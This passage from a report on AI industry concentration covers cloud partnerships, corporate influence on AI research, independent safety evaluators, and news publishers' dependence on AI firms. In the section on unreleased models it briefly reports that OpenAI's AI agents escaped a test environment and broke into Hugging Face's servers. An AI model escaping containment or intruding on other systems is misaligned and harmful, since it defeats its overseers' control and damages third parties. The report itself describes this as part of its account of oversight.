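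The inquiry has had little visible effect so far. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman, describes the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, issued a partly dissenting statement when the report came out.

### Where the partnerships stand in late 2026

After Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power in January 2025, the two companies depended on each other, according to the AI Now Institute. In spring 2025 Microsoft still received 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, had access to its intellectual property, and was the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models for other businesses to build on. Microsoft could also effectively block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that would keep OpenAI's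 most advanced technology from Microsoft.

Microsoft and OpenAI reached a settlement in October 2025. Microsoft accepted OpenAI's conversion and kept about 27 percent of the company. It also gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's computing contracts before anyone else. This gave OpenAI more freedom to choose its suppliers, but OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Anthropic's position is clearer because it had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. After the sale, Amazon would hold 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, but their shares would generally carry no votes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). A company called Founder LLC would have 50.1 percent of the voting power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*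 (2026), Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep running Anthropic as long as enough of them stay.

Rikap describes the same kind of share structure at Google's parent company, Alphabet, to show how a minority can control a company that others mostly own. At the end of 2023, Google's founders had 51.5 percent of the votes through a class of shares that made up only 7 percent of the total. At Anthropic, such a structure prevents Amazon and Google, the cloud companies that invested in Anthropic, from outvoting the founders, though they could still influence the company as suppliers.

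Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blamed computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than computing under its multi-year contracts. This is good evidence that suppliers can take a large part of a developer's income when capacity is short. However, Anthropic would have made an operating profit without $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

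To replace the expensive computing, Anthropic has signed long contracts and is developing its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and is expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

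At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $68 billion, so the $895 billion equals roughly 13 years of revenue. If, for illustration, it spread the payments evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. One more quarter of growth at the latest rate of 47 percent would raise its annual revenue to about $100 billion, enough to cover the payments but leave little for other costs. The commitments are manageable if rapid growth continues for a while and dangerous if it stops soon. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a sixth of what it has promised to spend.

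Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic, as Brennan and colleagues pointed out in 2025, but this doesn't give them control of its decisions. Anthropic has enough money to choose among suppliers and is reducing its reliance on short-term rentals. It still depends heavily on the companies that provide chips and data centres, and long contracts may tie it to some of them for years.

The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. A company that builds a data centre for one developer needs that developer to keep paying, and Amazon and Google would lose part of the value of their stakes if Anthropic failed. Such changes in value can be large. Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. This accounting loss for Anthropic was a gain for the noteholders, which a fall in Anthropic's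 value would reverse.

### If the boom ends

The failure of a large developer could cause losses well beyond its partners. When companies are each other's investors, customers and lenders, a failure at one can quickly affect the others, and outsiders may not know who will bear the loss.

In Fortune (2026), the historian Liaquat Ahamed compares AI investment with the building of American railways. The railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending on them reached nearly 5 percent of national output in the early 1870s. Ahamed writes that until recently most investors thought AI was safer, because Big Tech was paying for much of the construction out of its profits. That protection would weaken if the companies had to borrow heavily to keep building.

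In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US telecommunications regulator, warns that an AI bust like that of the railways could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Railway history supports part of this warning. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts that US railways consolidated after the Panic of 1873, a financial crisis, and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railway mileage.

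But many of the companies that had built the railways went bankrupt, and a syndicate led by the banker J.P. Morgan reorganised some of them. The bust therefore favoured those who had money afterwards, not necessarily those who had built the most. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have built a great deal, but they also have profitable businesses outside AI, whereas most railway companies had no profitable business besides railways.

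In the hypothetical investment, the developer's failure would cost the cloud company an $18 billion stake and $2 billion of revenue a year. If the cloud company were otherwise healthy, it could hire the developer's engineers cheaply and use the technology to improve its own models, as Wheeler fears. If it had borrowed to build data centres for ten such developers and most of them failed, it might have to sell some data centres to repay its lenders. Computing would then become cheaper for whoever was left, including universities and new companies. Princeton CITP adds that open-weight models, like railway tracks that outlasted their owners, might be among the useful assets that survive a crash.

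Cloud companies have absorbed some start-ups without formally buying them. According to the FTC, in 2024 Microsoft made a deal with Inflection, Google with Character.AI and Amazon with Adept, and each start-up's chief executive took a senior job at the larger company. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. After a crash, similar deals would cost much less, but the cloud companies might also have fewer customers for their existing data centres.

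## Company influence over AI research

While Rikap asks who ends up owning what university researchers produce, other critics ask who decides what those researchers study. Companies can influence that decision by hiring academics, funding those who stay at universities, controlling the compute and models that research requires, and setting the problems and benchmarks used to measure progress.

### Hiring academics

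In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published an article in *Science* with some of the broadest figures on companies' share of AI research. It compares graduates' jobs, conference papers, models and benchmark results over about twenty years. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces the article.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
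| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time for which industry, alone or with universities, held the best result on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

The number of AI professors hired away by companies also rose eightfold after 2006. Graduates of many subjects take jobs in industry, and in 2020 the share of AI graduates who did so was still below the average for engineering. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson were more concerned that AI lacks the usual division of labour, in which universities do basic research and companies apply it. In 2017, Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and companies started using it almost immediately. A company that hires people to improve its products therefore also gains influence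 over basic research.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) searched 78,187 papers on natural language processing for authors who worked at any of the 100 largest publicly traded technology companies. The share of papers with such an author rose from 5 percent in 2017 to 14 percent in 2022. Both figures are probably too low, because the search left out private companies such as OpenAI.

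### Funding those who stay

For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. They found enough information on 149 of the 267 professors, and 77 of these (52 percent) had received such money at some point. Among professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015, the figure was 19 out of 33 (58 percent).

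Of the 33 ethics researchers whose funding could be classified, 58 percent had received company money. The share was the same among all the professors working on AI (48 of 83), so the figures don't suggest that the companies singled out ethics researchers. Another 16 ethics researchers gave too little information to classify, and if none of them had company money, the share among ethics researchers would fall to 39 percent. Abdalla and Abdalla also report that 32 of the 33 had some financial link to the companies, but they count a student internship the same as a research grant.

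Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues later looked up 681 authors from the leading language-research conference of 2022. Of the professors with information online, 66 percent had received industry funding. The share was 72 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Europe. Among students, 74 percent had held an industry scholarship or internship.

The share of papers that report company funding is much lower than the share of researchers who have received it at some point in their careers. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that named a company as a funder rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year of their data. The studies of careers count a professor who won a Google award years ago as funded, but this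 study counts a paper only if it acknowledges company funding.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no funding. But the type of funding only weakly predicts how often a particular paper will be cited, with a correlation of 0.133, or less than 2 percent of the variation. Gnewuch and Ruas also call company-funded research increasingly insular because it tends to cite other company-funded work. By their own measure, however, the tendency to cite papers from the same group was even stronger in the other two groups.

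Acknowledgements can also omit ties to companies. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for recent funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, employment there, or work with the companies' staff. They found that 49 percent of the articles had ties that the journals' rules would cover, but only 20 percent disclosed any tie. A third of the academic editors also had ties.

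When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Their study is about social media, so the figure may not apply to AI, but the gap in disclosure is still a reason to treat counts of company funding based on acknowledgements as minimums.

### Controlling compute and models

University researchers who take no company money may still lack the computing power to run their experiments. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones. In Canada, academics' demand for graphics processors on the national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand.

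According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), teams made up entirely of industry researchers trained about 81 percent of large-scale models in 2022. Chinese research organisations trained a notable share of the rest.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that researchers without powerful computers can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about the largest ones. Cloud credits provide some of the missing computing power, but Marciniak warns that they may also steer universities towards topics that suit the provider's platform and make results harder for others to reproduce. These risks are plausible, but the article reviews other people's work and doesn't test them by comparing researchers with and without credits.

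Researchers without a computing cluster cannot train very large models, whatever they think of companies such as Google. But *The Compute Divide* acknowledges that plenty of academic research needs little compute. Researchers can also examine open-weight models without the developer's permission.

### Deciding what counts as progress

Companies may also influence researchers who don't need their money or computers, through the benchmarks that guide a field's work. Until 2017, universities held the best result in sentiment analysis (identifying the emotional tone of a text) 77 percent of the time. From 2020, industry always held it, alone or with a university. Koch and colleagues found that datasets from a few institutions dominate AI research, though those institutions include universities and governments.

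In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues tried to identify what the field rewards. They took 100 of the most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and recorded every quality that the text presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 papers, the ability to generalise in 89 and efficiency in 84. None mentioned justice or autonomy. Sixty-eight didn't mention any need in society, and only two referred to possible harm.

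Over the same decade, the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24 to 55 percent. The share with ties to companies through either authors or funding nearly doubled to 79 percent, about the same as the share with ties to universities.

Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers define values such as performance in ways that concentrate power. If a paper has to beat the previous best score, and the surest way to do that is with a larger model, the requirement favours whoever owns the most chips. But corporate involvement in the field doesn't establish that companies caused it to value performance. Engineers valued performance long before Google existed, and a paper about a faster algorithm may have no reason to discuss justice. To connect the values to the companies, a study would have to find that corporate papers differ from otherwise similar university papers, or that the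 field's values changed as the companies arrived. Birhane and colleagues leave comparisons between years to later work.

### From "funded by" to "shaped by"

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) makes the best-known argument that these dependencies amount to capture. She attributes the celebrated advances of the previous decade mainly to concentrated data and compute, not to scientific breakthroughs. If that is right, a university that wants to work on modern AI must rely on the few companies that own those resources. The companies then gain influence over the direction of AI and the institutions that study it. They can also affect what the public knows about AI's costs while governments are considering how to regulate it.

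Whittaker compares technology companies' influence over AI research to the US military's dominance during the Cold War, which shaped academic knowledge and led to dissenters being punished. The comparison shows that a powerful sponsor can distort research, but it doesn't show that technology companies have distorted it as much as the military did.

The claim about breakthroughs is too strong, because the transformer was an important advance in basic research. But correcting it does little to weaken the case against the companies, since Google's researchers made that advance. It is harder to show that dependence on companies gives them influence over research, because a researcher can use Microsoft's servers and still criticise Microsoft. *Capital and CHI* (2025) extends Whittaker's argument to research on how people interact with computers, but it is a theoretical paper and doesn't test whether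 dependence leads to influence.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how companies can shift a field's focus by supporting honest researchers whose interests already suit them. In a hypothetical field, 50 researchers study how a platform's design spreads falsehoods and another 50 study why users share them. Each writes two papers a year. If a company funds 20 of the researchers who study users, and the extra staff allows each of them to write four papers a year, the field will produce 140 papers a year about users and 100 about design. No researcher has changed a conclusion, but a reader of the literature will see more about users' mistakes than about the company's product.

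Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms' own features affect what spreads. There were also nearly twice as many papers on people sharing misinformation, although each attracted about half as many citations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether industry ties changed researchers' priorities or companies chose researchers whose priorities already suited them. Companies may also have approached people who were already prominent.

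Stronger evidence could come from comparing researchers who narrowly won a company's grant with those who narrowly missed it. If the winners later wrote less, or more favourably, about the company's products, the money would be a likely cause. This comparison would not show whether the company chose researchers who already suited it, because it may have liked both groups' projects. Tracking a field's topics before and after a large funding programme began could help detect such selection. None of the studies described here uses either method.

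Internal documents can show intent more directly. Lawsuits against tobacco companies revealed in 1998 that the industry had looked for scientists who would blame lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Abdalla and Abdalla have no comparable archive for technology companies and say that they can't prove intent. But they cite leaked instructions from Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and to consult policy and public relations staff on certain topics. The instructions are good evidence of a company shaping its employees' papers, including those they write with academics, but they don't show what happens to professors who only receive a grant.

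### What industry research has contributed

Companies have paid for much research that others can use. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two free programming tools that much academic work depends on. Companies have also released trained models. In 2021 US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI, while companies worldwide spent over $340 billion. Most of the companies' money didn't go to open research, but governments would have to spend far more to replace even a small part of that spending.

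*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) describes university, industry and joint projects as each offering a different mix of novelty and impact. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) argues against measuring influence by the share of corporate authors and instead traces how particular ideas spread. Gnewuch and Ruas summarise the second paper as finding that the most influential work came from collaborations between companies and universities.

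Company employees have also produced some of the best-known criticism of commercial AI. Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft in 2018 when she and the academic Joy Buolamwini documented racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition systems.

These examples show that research with corporate ties can be valuable. Researchers still depend on the companies, though, because a company that publishes its methods this year can stop next year. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues note that outsiders had to wait almost a year for access to OpenAI's GPT-3, and then could use only some of its functions. Gnewuch and Ruas think the fall in company-funded conference papers after 2020 may be partly due to companies publishing through their own channels instead, where outside experts don't review the work before publication.

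### Studying unreleased models

By 2026 the leading companies had models more capable than those they had released, and outsiders could study the unreleased models only with permission. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the raw text in which the models reasoned before answering. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

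METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. OpenAI could therefore have stopped publication, which is more direct evidence of control than any count of grants. It isn't evidence that OpenAI changed METR's findings.

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

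In the dispute that followed, OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

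Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

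Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's account is correct without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it. An employer can have legitimate reasons to protect secrets, and OpenAI may have acted on them. But evaluators learn a great deal from employees, who may say less if they believe a conversation could get them fired. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct.

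Six days after the dismissals became public, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

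OpenAI has also endorsed outside assessment in principle. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as a way to check safety claims and guard against blind spots. Chan reports that the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

Funding remains an obstacle to evaluators' independence. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

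Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. SE Gyges had rejected that comparison a month before the agreement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic allows it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Social ties don't prove that a report is biased, and disclosing them counts in METR's favour. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

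The companies' choice of evaluators also affects which questions get answered. These evaluations mainly cover dangerous behaviour by models and the companies' precautions against it, which safety researchers study. They offer little to economists who want to see cloud contracts or sociologists who want to know what data workers earn. On those subjects, critical scholars still rely on leaks, voluntary disclosures and, occasionally, regulators with the power to demand documents.

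## How news organisations depend on AI companies

Newspapers publish many of the leaks about technology companies but also depend on those companies. Publishers supply AI developers with text, buy tools from them and compete with them for readers. Media scholars have studied this dependence closely because it could make the press less able to scrutinise the companies. Each side's power depends on how easily it could do without the other.

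### Infrastructural capture

Since the 1970s, economists have used "capture" to describe a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees. Other scholars later applied the idea to the press. In 2018, the journalism scholar Efrat Nechushtai added the category of infrastructural capture, in which an organisation can't keep operating without the services of the businesses it should be scrutinising. Nechushtai compares this to a bank holding the keys to its regulator's offices.

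Google and Facebook gave newsrooms money, software and training. One Google programme trained more than 4,000 American journalists in its first year, about a tenth of the profession. Newsrooms could turn down this support more easily than they could give up the readers the two companies sent them. Reports from 2011 to 2015 traced about a third of news sites' traffic to search engines and another third to social media, and few sites could have survived losing both.

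Such dependence has affected coverage before. Western Union ran the telegraph lines that American newspapers relied on, and used that position to secure coverage that suited its business. Nechushtai doesn't claim that Google and Facebook have done the same, and leaves it to other researchers to measure any effect on the news.

An owner has more direct control over a newsroom than a supplier does. *Media Capture* (2026), a report by the advocacy group MediaJustice, cites the example of Paramount Skydance, which was acquiring Warner Bros. Discovery in early 2026. David Ellison runs the company, which is financed by the fortune of his father, Larry Ellison, the founder of the cloud company Oracle.

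### Buying AI tools

Nechushtai wrote before ChatGPT, when technology companies mainly controlled how news reached readers. Felix Simon argued in *Uneasy Bedfellows* (2022) that AI could extend these companies' control to how journalists produce the news. Simon examined this argument in *Escape Me If You Can* (2024), using interviews with 121 news workers at 33 leading publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany, and with 31 experts, and found that AI was making publishers more dependent on platform companies.

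In a later interview with Columbia Journalism Review, Simon said that the New York Times can afford to develop AI tools itself, but most newsrooms have to buy them from technology companies because of the cost. Simon warns of lock-in, which would shift power to the suppliers and reduce newsrooms' autonomy. The 2024 study covered leading publishers, so it provides less evidence about small ones, which have the fewest alternatives. Interviews can also show how dependent people feel without showing how difficult or expensive it would be to leave their suppliers.

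The cost of switching AI companies depends on the task. A reporter who uses a model to transcribe interviews can send the next recording to another company. A publisher that has built its archive and publishing system around one cloud's tools would have to do an expensive rewrite of that software, like any other cloud customer. A small newsroom can't train a large model, but it can download an open-weight one and run it on its own computers.

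Running a model in-house also helps to protect sources. In 2015 Vodafone Australia admitted to hacking the phone of a reporter, one of its own customers, to identify her source for a critical story about the company. A newsroom that sends leaked documents to an outside AI service has to trust the supplier with them, even when the leak concerns that supplier. For simple tasks, publishers can leave a particular supplier fairly easily, but most still need to get their models from another company.

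### Which publishers get paid

As suppliers of text, publishers are in a weaker position. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Courtney Radsch divides the licensing market into three tiers:

- AI companies sign confidential deals with well-known national and international publishers, which are also the ones most able to sue.
- More than a dozen intermediaries, including the start-up TollBit as well as Cloudflare and Microsoft, help publishers detect crawlers, block them or charge them.
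- Local newspapers, regional broadcasters, indigenous media and many publishers in languages other than English get practically nothing.

Radsch wrote the underlying report with Karina Montoya at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. According to the institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, the two held more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, other creators and licensing start-ups. Because licensing deals are confidential, even publishers that have one can't easily tell whether they got a good price.

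The deals haven't protected publishers' traffic either. Publishers with a deal initially received noticeably more clicks from AI products than those without, but Radsch reports that this advantage had almost vanished by the end of 2025. Click-through rates from AI systems fell six-fold over the same period. Licensing may also favour the largest buyers. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that newcomers must now compete for training data before they can compete on their models.

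A developer can usually refuse a publisher's price for training data because leaving out any one newspaper makes almost no difference to the model, according to the legal scholar Matthew Sag. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write that much at its current rate. Sag therefore thinks licensing can't work for training as a whole.

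Radsch replies that training on publishers' work as a whole enabled the models to write coherent prose and get facts right. Both claims can be true, because a developer might lose a great deal if every newspaper withheld its articles but hardly anything if one did. A single publisher would then have little bargaining power even though the industry had a lot.

Publishers are in a stronger position when answering a question requires today's news, which old copies of the web don't contain. A chatbot can get that news through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant pages and writes its answer from them. Sag accepts that the case for licensing some of these uses is plausible. Radsch thinks publishers should be paid for both training and retrieval, because retrieval would be useless without the trained model.

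A publisher that gets no deal can ask AI crawlers to stay off its site, but some crawlers ignore the request. The Open Markets Institute reports that the rate at which AI bots bypass such restrictions rose from 3.3 to 12.9 percent in six months. These figures cover AI bots in general, not just the leading developers' crawlers.

### The lawsuits

Publishers that can't agree on a price with a developer can sue, if they have the money. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) lists The New York Times, the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis as plaintiffs in the main American litigation over AI companies' use of news. OpenAI and Microsoft want the judge to decide without a trial that fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission, covers what they did with the articles.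 In a brief of 23 October 2026, the publishers replied that neither training nor retrieval is fair use and that they never gave implied permission.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that OpenAI cites briefs from 20 outside parties, including the US government. The government's support fits Srnicek's account of an alliance between the companies and the state, though it may simply reflect how officials read the law. Montoya (2026) wrote on 7 December in *News orgs steer AI development away from Big Tech’s capture* that the publishers were still waiting to learn whether the case would go to trial.

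If the AI companies win the lawsuits over training, they will have less reason to pay publishers for the use of their articles. If the publishers win, the first to benefit will probably be those that own the rights to millions of articles and can afford years of litigation. A local paper would gain only if the ruling led to payments for publishers that hadn't sued.

### AI answers that replace visits

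Search engines used to compete with publishers mainly for advertising. With AI Overviews, Google also competes to answer the reader's question. Publishers had been complaining about lost visits, but in September 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta refused to give them a way to keep their content out of Google's AI products, and noted that no publisher had testified.

The following spring, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provided better evidence from a field experiment with 1,065 American adults who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension for two weeks without knowing what it was for. The extension hid the overviews from one randomly chosen group, sent another group to Google's chatbot-like AI Mode and left the results unchanged for the rest. When the researchers swapped the groups, the effect reversed.

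Google showed an overview on about 41 percent of searches. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, gives the results for those searches:

| | Without the overview | With the overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per 100 searches | 62 | 37 |
| Searches that led to no website | 54% | 73% |

Links inside the overviews produced only about 7 percent of the remaining clicks, or two to three clicks per 100 searches. The experiment detected no loss to Google, as people searched as often as before and clicked on as many advertisements.

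The experiment measured visits to all websites, and the effect on news sites may differ. An overview can replace a page of cooking times more easily than a long investigation. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites evidence from a less direct comparison that the overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent, a smaller effect than the experiment found.

Google disputes that publishers are worse off. In 2025 its head of search said that the number of clicks was stable and their quality had improved. But in an experiment described in ProMarket, visitors stayed on websites equally long, and left immediately equally often, with or without AI overviews. Google also challenged the method of an earlier Pew Research Center study, which found that people clicked an ordinary link on 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of those without.

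Participants didn't rate search any better with overviews, so Radsch concludes that users gain nothing measurable from them. The overviews could still save users a little time. A two-week experiment also can't show how many people would gradually leave Google for a chatbot if Google removed the overviews. If many did, publishers might lose the visits anyway.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

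Google now lets sites opt out of its AI answers, but few publishers would gain by doing so alone. Suppose three newspapers report a council vote, and people search for the result 1,000 times. At the experiment's average rates, the papers would share 620 visits if Google showed no AI overview, about 207 each. If it showed one, they would share 370, about 123 each, including 9 from the overview's links.

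A paper that opts out alone loses those 9 visits, because Google can still write the overview from the other two. If all three opt out and Google has no other source, the overview disappears and each gains about 83 visits. No paper would then have a reason to return, because it would get all 26 clicks from the overview's links but only about 141 visits in total. Opting out together fails if the council posts the result on its own website.

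Publishers that AI answers cite frequently have more to lose by opting out. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of these features to measure how many visits they had been sending. One site is weak evidence, but the prospect of losing 21% of clicks would make most publishers hesitate, which may help explain why Liu found so few withdrawals.

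Publishers have had more success when they acted together and could turn to a court or regulator. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would use anything business accounts shared on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp to develop its AI. News organisations in many countries protested. Montoya reports that Norwegian publishers won a court order against the change, that Brazil followed, and that the CMA opened an investigation. Meta then postponed the change indefinitely and promised to consult publishers first.

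The CMA's order on Google's AI answers also followed a campaign by publishers, academics and others. The order gives publishers the right to opt out and requires Google to give them data on clicks from its AI features, which Google had long refused to do. Publishers could use these data to bargain, because they would know what they gain from being cited. But the order doesn't require Google to pay them, and Montoya criticises Google for trying to bundle several AI products into a single opt-out.

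### Personal agents as the next gateway

Since mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant. In November the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warned that a few companies could dominate these agents. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, summarises the argument that if people let an agent shop, send messages and fetch the news for them, its owner can influence which articles they see and how the agent presents them. A reader who asks for the morning's news might never see a list of newspapers to choose from.

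Colville expects the largest companies to dominate because they can build agents into products that people already use. According to him, Google's assistant is linked to 29 of its products and Microsoft's to 18. An agent that has handled somebody's email and calendar for years would also be hard to replace.

Aral, Li and Zuo, in *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025. AI answers were less varied than ordinary results in every category studied, and they linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones do, which may be part of the reason. The study concerns AI search, and an agent that knows its user's favourite newspapers might choose sources differently.

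Six companies are competing, so no single agent is yet a gateway that publishers can't avoid. Colville accepts that the risks are lower when people can switch easily. In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer see a more immediate danger in phone makers and other operating system owners shutting out rival agents than in agents becoming gatekeepers themselves. They find the EU's Digital Markets Act surprisingly well suited to the near-term problems.

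Websites can also block agents. Lawfare reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. Amazon can do this because shoppers will visit its site anyway, but a local newspaper that blocked agents might lose readers who rely on them.

AI agents might help publishers by weakening Google. KGI's *Agentic Information Future*, a research initiative at Georgetown University, says agents could disrupt or replace search engines and social media as gatekeepers. A publisher that could reach readers through several competing agents would be less dependent on any one company than a publisher that gets most of its visitors from Google.

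Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* explains that people can already assemble an agent from parts made by different suppliers. But such agents need access to the large platforms, and Meta blocked rival assistants from WhatsApp until the Italian competition authority and the European Commission intervened. Meanwhile, OpenAI has hired OpenClaw's creator.

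## How concentrated the industry is, and whether open and cheap models change that

Six companies offer personal agents, but the market could still be highly concentrated if one of them has nearly all the customers. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000 (100 squared), while a market split equally among a hundred companies has an HHI of 100.

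### Working out the index

In the cloud market of 2023, Amazon had about 32 percent, Microsoft 22 and Google 11. The squares of these shares are 1,024, 484 and 121, which add up to 1,629. The full index depends on how the other 35 percent is divided. It would be 1,804 if seven companies had 5 percent each, and 1,664 if 35 companies had 1 percent each.

US competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Only the version with seven smaller companies would qualify, even though the three largest companies have the same shares in both. From 2010 to 2023 the threshold was 2,500, which neither version reaches.

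The result also depends on what counts as one company. Treating two companies with shares of *a* and *b* as one raises their contribution to the index from *a*² + *b*² to (*a* + *b*)², an increase of 2*ab*. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI received 39 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and Microsoft 30 percent. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and both companies' products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. They contribute 2,421 to the index as separate companies and 4,761 as one. The difference of 2,340 is by itself more than the 1,800 mark.

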